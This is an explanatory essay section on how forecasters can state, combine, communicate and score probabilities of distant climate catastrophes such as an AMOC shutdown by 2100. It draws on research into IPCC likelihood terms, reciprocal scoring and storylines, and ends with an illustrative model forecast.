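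## How should a forecaster state the chance of a distant catastrophe?

Forecasters can state a probability for 2100 clearly enough for others to check, compare and revise it, even though nobody can show today that it is accurate. To do this, they need to define the event precisely, fix the years, state the emissions path and take some care with very small numbers. Some climate scientists think it is better to give no number for the worst events.

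### Define an event that someone could judge

A usable definition specifies a measurement, a threshold, a deadline and a source for settling disputes. "The AMOC will collapse" lacks all four, so a forecaster could instead write "The AMOC's flow at 26°N will average less than 6 Sv over some ten-year period ending by 2100, according to the monitoring programme there."

Thresholds based on death tolls can be ambiguous. For example, the threshold of 830 million deaths in five years for a global catastrophe does not specify whether ordinary deaths count. Roughly 300 million people die in any five years, so if those deaths count, a disaster that kills another 530 million would meet the threshold.

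A forecaster also needs a rule for what counts as "caused by climate change". Suppose someone puts the chance of a nuclear war that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 5%, and thinks it would be 4% if the climate stopped warming today. The same person sees almost no chance that heat, floods or hunger alone would kill so many. Depending on the rule, that person's estimate of the climate risk could be any of these:

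| Rule | Which wars count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | None | About 0% |
| Necessary cause | Those that would not have happened without further warming | 1% |
| Contributing cause | Any that warming made more likely | 5% |

Good Judgment used the necessary-cause rule for its extinction questions. The rule is sensible, but after a real war nobody could observe whether the war would have happened anyway. It is easier to ask forecasters for two probabilities, one for the world they expect and one for the same world without further warming, and report the difference.

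Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend this approach for judging policies. They ask for the chance of an outcome as things stand, and then for the chance if a government adopted the policy immediately and nothing else changed. Ordinary conditional questions can mislead. For example, governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is getting worse, so a forecaster who believes masks save lives might still expect more deaths in a world with a mask mandate. Emissions raise the same problem. A world that cuts them quickly is probably also more cooperative, so a lower risk of war in that world would not be entirely due to the cooler climate.

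### Attach the probability to a year and an emissions path

Forecasters can give the chance of an event by a fixed year, or the year by which its chance reaches, say, 50%. The two are logically equivalent, but people give different answers depending on which they are asked for. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, found this effect in every prediction question and averaged the two kinds of answer. Asking both ways is a simple test of whether a forecaster has a settled view.

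Forecasts for a fixed year are easier to compare and score. Tetlock and colleagues could score their 25-year forecasts because each had a fixed deadline. For climate risks, 2040, 2050 and 2100 are natural choices.

Each figure should first assume an emissions path. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with low emissions, 5% with intermediate emissions and 12% with very high emissions, and gives those paths probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The overall chance is

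0.2 × 2% + 0.6 × 5% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.8%.

A reader who gives very high emissions only a 5% chance and intermediate emissions a 75% chance can recalculate the total as about 4.8%. If the forecaster had published only the 5.8% total, nobody could tell whether a disagreement was about the climate or about energy policy.

### Work out how much of the risk comes early

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant h, the chance that the event happens within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. A forecast of 10% by 2100, counted from 2026, covers 74 years and implies a rate of about 0.14% a year. At that rate, the chance is 2% by 2040 and 3.4% by 2050.

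A constant rate makes little sense for a risk that grows with warming. The table shows four ways to reach the same 10%:

| How the yearly risk changes | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2.0% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Doubles every 20 years | 0.5% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Rises in a straight line from zero in 2026 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Halves every 20 years | 4.3% | 6.2% | 10% |

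The last row could describe a danger that societies gradually learn to manage. People who agree on the figure for 2100 can therefore give figures for 2040 that differ by a factor of about 11, so anyone who works out a 2040 figure from a 2100 figure should say how the risk changes over time.

A forecast for 2100 should also change over time, even without new evidence about the climate. If the catastrophe has not happened by 2050, a forecaster who assumed a constant rate should put the chance for the rest of the century at 6.9%, while one who assumed a rate rising in a straight line should put it at 9%, because a rising rate places more of the danger after 2050.

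Hazard rates suit events such as wars and harvest failures better than the crossing of a threshold. The Greenland calculation earlier gave a 43% chance that warming has already passed the threshold, which a hazard rate starting in 2026 leaves out. The chance then rises to 71% by 2050 and 87% by 2100, which implies a rate of about 2.8% a year before 2050 and 1.6% a year afterwards. The rate falls because the world warms more slowly after 2050 in the warming scenario used for that calculation. If warming stopped, the rate would drop to zero, but a forecaster who assumed a constant rate would keep adding risk every year.

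### Show the separate forecasts as well as the combined one

If five people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the mean is 2.2% and the median is 0.1%. A newspaper could report either "about 1 in 45" or "1 in 1,000" from the same five answers.

As with Good Judgment's extinction forecasts, one high answer can dominate the mean. Here the 10% answer accounts for nine-tenths of the mean, which would be about 0.3% without that answer. The median has the opposite fault, because it doesn't reflect how high the top answer is.

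Whether the mean or the median is better depends on why the five disagree. If one of them has the right model of the world and nobody can tell which, the chance of catastrophe is the mean of their answers. If all five are making rough guesses from the same evidence, and a guess is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the median is better. Real groups are probably somewhere in between. It seems best to publish every answer, or at least the lowest, median, mean and highest, and to say which one a decision relies on.

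Very low answers need a further check. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 11 in 100,000, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possible mistake. A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the argument's estimate, but by at most 1 in 100,000. Ord and his co-authors tested this idea on safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The idea applies equally to claims that warming almost certainly can't cause extinction.

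### Choose the format before asking

The way a question is asked can affect the estimate of a small probability more than what the forecaster knows. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a survey of several hundred members of the public for the Forecasting Research Institute. Their median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. After seeing the odds of eight to ten unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, the same people gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 5% chance means an expected 415 million deaths, while 1 in 15 million means about 550.

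The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. When the researchers removed the smallest odds from the list, several people chose the smallest that remained. They may have had no number in mind and wanted only to say "very unlikely". The second round also made two changes at once, showing people examples and asking for odds instead of percentages. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its tournament suggested separating the two effects by showing some people percentages that include very small examples and others odds no smaller than 1 in 100.

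An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably weaker for experts, who already had views on the subject, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could change their answers by a factor of a hundred. Karger said that as of 2024 nobody had tried the experiment on either group.

Examples of known probabilities can also help forecasters. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The actual chance is about 1 in 50,000. This is one anecdote, but researchers can run the same test on many rare causes of death with known rates. Until they know more, organisers should offer examples across the whole range from 50%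 to 1 in a million or less, and publish the list with the results.

Forecasters should also be free to give precise answers. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that converting geopolitical forecasts into words, or into a few broad categories, makes them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Jeffrey Friedman, a co-author of the research, added that precision helps most with very rare events. Forecasters estimating the chance of extinction should therefore be able to answer in fractions of a percent.

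### Put a number next to every word

Readers badly misunderstand the IPCC's likelihood terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. One said that the Atlantic overturning circulation was very unlikely to undergo a large abrupt transition this century. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the IPCC meant and the lowest and highest probabilities it could mean. Some saw only the sentences, while others could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time.

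| Term | IPCC meaning | Readers whose range fitted, no table | Readers whose range fitted, with table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% |

About half of each group took "very unlikely" to mean a chance above 10%, even at its lowest. The table of definitions helped only a little, so printing one at the front of a report is not enough.

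People tend to read the IPCC's probability terms, such as "very likely", as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Budescu, Por and others found this pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). According to Fordham University, most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports an average of 41% for "very unlikely".

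Budescu told SciDev.Net that the public may underestimate some risks as a result. This is true of effects the IPCC calls very likely, such as more frequent heatwaves. But for a catastrophe the IPCC calls very unlikely, the same habit makes the danger look greater than scientists think it is.

According to Fordham, readers interpreted the most extreme terms correctly twice as often when the researchers put the numerical range beside the term in each sentence. Forecasters should therefore write "very unlikely (less than 10%)" every time, or give only the number.

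The format of a number also affects how people respond to it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%", and "5 in 100" more worrying than "1 in 20". It suggests using frequencies for risks below 1%, keeping the same denominator when comparing risks, and giving more than one format. For example, "1 in 1,000 by 2050 and 40 in 1,000 by 2100" is easier to compare than "1 in 1,000 and 1 in 25". However, *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites a weather experiment in which people understood probabilities better than frequencies. It also describes experiments in which well-calibrated probabilities improved people's decisions and increased their trust in the forecast, which suggests that ordinary readers can handle numbers.

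### Should there be a number at all?

Lam and Majszak's review distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that the IPCC does not separate. Uncertainty is "high" when experts know relatively little but still broadly agree on how the system works and what could happen. It is "deep" when they don't know or agree on either of these. Tipping points involve both kinds. Under deep uncertainty, a single probability can make experts seem to know more than they do. If one expert says 0% and another says 20%, the average is 10%, the same as if both had studied the question thoroughly and agreed on 10%.

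As an alternative, the climate scientist Theodore Shepherd and colleagues proposed in 2018 that researchers describe a "storyline", a physically consistent chain of events and its causes, without estimating its probability beforehand. For the AMOC, a storyline might begin with deep mixing south of Greenland stopping in the 2050s, then trace the effects of colder winters and drier summers on European harvests and food prices. A ministry could use it to check whether its grain reserves would last, without knowing how likely those events are.

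The Paris workshop of the WCRP and IPCC recommended using storylines under deep uncertainty and replacing the IPCC's phrase "low-likelihood, high-impact". In AR6, that label covered both outcomes whose probability is low and outcomes whose probability is not well known. Participants objected that readers would take "low likelihood" to mean that the IPCC had assessed the probability and found it to be low. They proposed the term "high impact potential" (HIP) for events whose probability is not well known but whose consequences would be severe on a large scale.

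The change makes sense, because the chance that the AMOC will be heading for a shutdown by 2100 could be anywhere from about 10% to over 50%, and "low likelihood" describes that range poorly. But the new name does not help anyone who has to decide how much to spend. The workshop participants had not given up on probabilities. Their sessions on communication listed "How likely are they to happen?" among the big unanswered questions, and scientists preparing a related assessment for the WCRP told the workshop that they were considering an expert elicitation.

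**The case for numbers.** Karger argues that governments already rely on forecasts of catastrophe but rarely state them. Anyone who spends money to reduce a risk has assumed that it is big enough to matter. A published number lets people see where they disagree. Repeated surveys could also show how opinion changes, as surveys of economists have done for inflation expectations since the 1960s.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, defend numerical probabilities against the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his co-authors, who think forecasting tournaments are useless for extreme events. Tetlock's group illustrates the objection with a climate example, in which slightly better forecasts of next year's temperature are worth nothing if the forecasters miss a 1 in 10,000 chance of a sudden 3 °C jump. Taleb's group would rather take precautions against any risk that could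 ruin the whole system. Tetlock's group replies that nobody has the resources to guard against every imaginable danger. Taleb's group accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, but dismissing those claims requires a judgement of probability, even if nobody writes it down.

They also separate how accurate a warning system is from when it should sound the alarm. In their hypothetical example, ordinary forecasters who want to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms in 67% of harmless cases, while superforecasters must accept them in 50%. Taleb's argument concerns how many false alarms society should tolerate, while better forecasting reduces how many are needed for the same protection.

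Tetlock and his co-authors concede, however, that their tournaments used events with probabilities between about 10% and 90%, and they expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. Nobody knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping.

Someone who prefers storylines can point out that people repeat a number without its caveats, as they did with Good Judgment's 1%. Someone who prefers numbers can reply that storylines lose their caveats too, as when newspapers reported Breakthrough's scenario for 2050 as a prediction. Adding detail also makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a storyline has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. Defenders of storylines would answer that they meant the story to test whether a plan would cope, not to forecast what will happen.

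A range of probabilities answers much of the objection to single numbers. The scientists in Kriegler's survey could give a lower and an upper probability, and many of their ranges were very wide. Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a grain reserve costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if a catastrophe happened. It is worth building if the chance of the catastrophe is above 2%. If the range is 5–40%, the reserve is worth building, and there is no need to argue further about the exact probability. A range of 0.1–10% includes values on both sides of 2%, so research that narrows it could be valuable.

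A forecaster should usually give a range, say how good the evidence is, and add a best estimate only if the range is too wide to settle the decision. A storyline of how the catastrophe could unfold is a useful addition, but it doesn't give a probability. If the evidence supports only a range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, it is better to report that range than to publish 50%.

### Score the forecast without waiting for 2100

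Forecasters improve when they find out how wrong they were, but nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100. Reciprocal scoring instead judges forecasters against other people's forecasts. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions win larger prizes. If each person expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, their best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer to the original question.

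The paper that proposed the method includes an experiment from June 2021. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The organisers offered one group prizes for accuracy, offered a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a third group that winners would be drawn at random. In the table, lower scores mean smaller errors, measured in standard deviations from the third group's average.

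| Group | Median error score |
|---|---|
| Prizes drawn at random | −0.34 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

People who tried to match good forecasters did about as well as people who tried to be accurate. On a stricter measure that also scored the ranges people gave, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but still better than the third group.

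This is encouraging, but the questions were about events less than a month away, on which the superforecasters were more accurate. Nobody has shown that any panel is accurate about catastrophes in 2100. The method can also reward people for hiding what they believe. Someone who thinks the risk is 30% but expects the other team to say 15% will win more by answering 15%. Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that only they have found. The paper's remedy is to use large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But large teams can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

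The 2022 existential-risk tournament used a similar measure. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the 20% of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst 20% put it at 7%. The figures for experts were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments better, which would be a reason to trust the lower figures. Another explanation is that people tend to assume others agree with them, as Wynes's survey of climate scientists found. Forecasters with unusually high estimates would then predict other people's answers badly, and those near the middle would predict them well even without understanding the arguments.

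Organisers can use early indicators to check forecasts against real events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend choosing several that are closely related to the distant outcome but not to each other, so that each adds information. For an AMOC shutdown, the indicators might include the depth of winter mixing south of Greenland, the measured flow at 26°N and the salinity of the South Atlantic. Forecasters predict these for 2030 or 2035, and organisers score the predictions in the usual way.

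An indicator is useful only if forecasters say beforehand how it would change their forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a shutdown at 10% and the chance that deep mixing stops by 2040 at 20%. They might say they would raise the chance of a shutdown to 30% if mixing stops and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. A forecaster who would raise the chance on bad news but leave it at 10% on good news has made a mistake, and anyone can point it out before 2040.

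The scoring rule should also penalise false certainty. The Brier score, which most tournaments use, is based on squared errors and hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. In Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's version, where 0 is perfect and 2 is worst, a forecaster who gave a 1% chance to an event that then happened scores 1.96, and one who gave it 0.1% scores 1.996. They prefer a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under that rule the same two forecasters score −4.6 and −6.9, and anyone who said the event was impossible scores minus infinity.

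### A model forecast

The forecast below is an illustration. Its figures are rough judgements chosen to show the form, and no model or survey produced them.

> The forecast event is a ten-year average AMOC flow below 6 Sv at 26°N, according to the monitoring programme there or, if that ends, the best published reconstruction. The chance that such a period ends by 2050 is about 1 in 1,000. By 2100 the chance is 10 in 1,000 with low emissions, 40 in 1,000 with intermediate emissions and 120 in 1,000 with very high emissions. If those emissions paths have probabilities of 25%, 65% and 10%, the overall chance by 2100 is about 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The plausible range is 1–15%, and confidence in the evidence is low. These figures are for a completed shutdown, and the chance of crossing a threshold by 2100 could be much higher. The 4% should rise to 10% if the average flow for 2031–2040 is below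 14 Sv, which has about a 25% chance, and fall to 2% otherwise.
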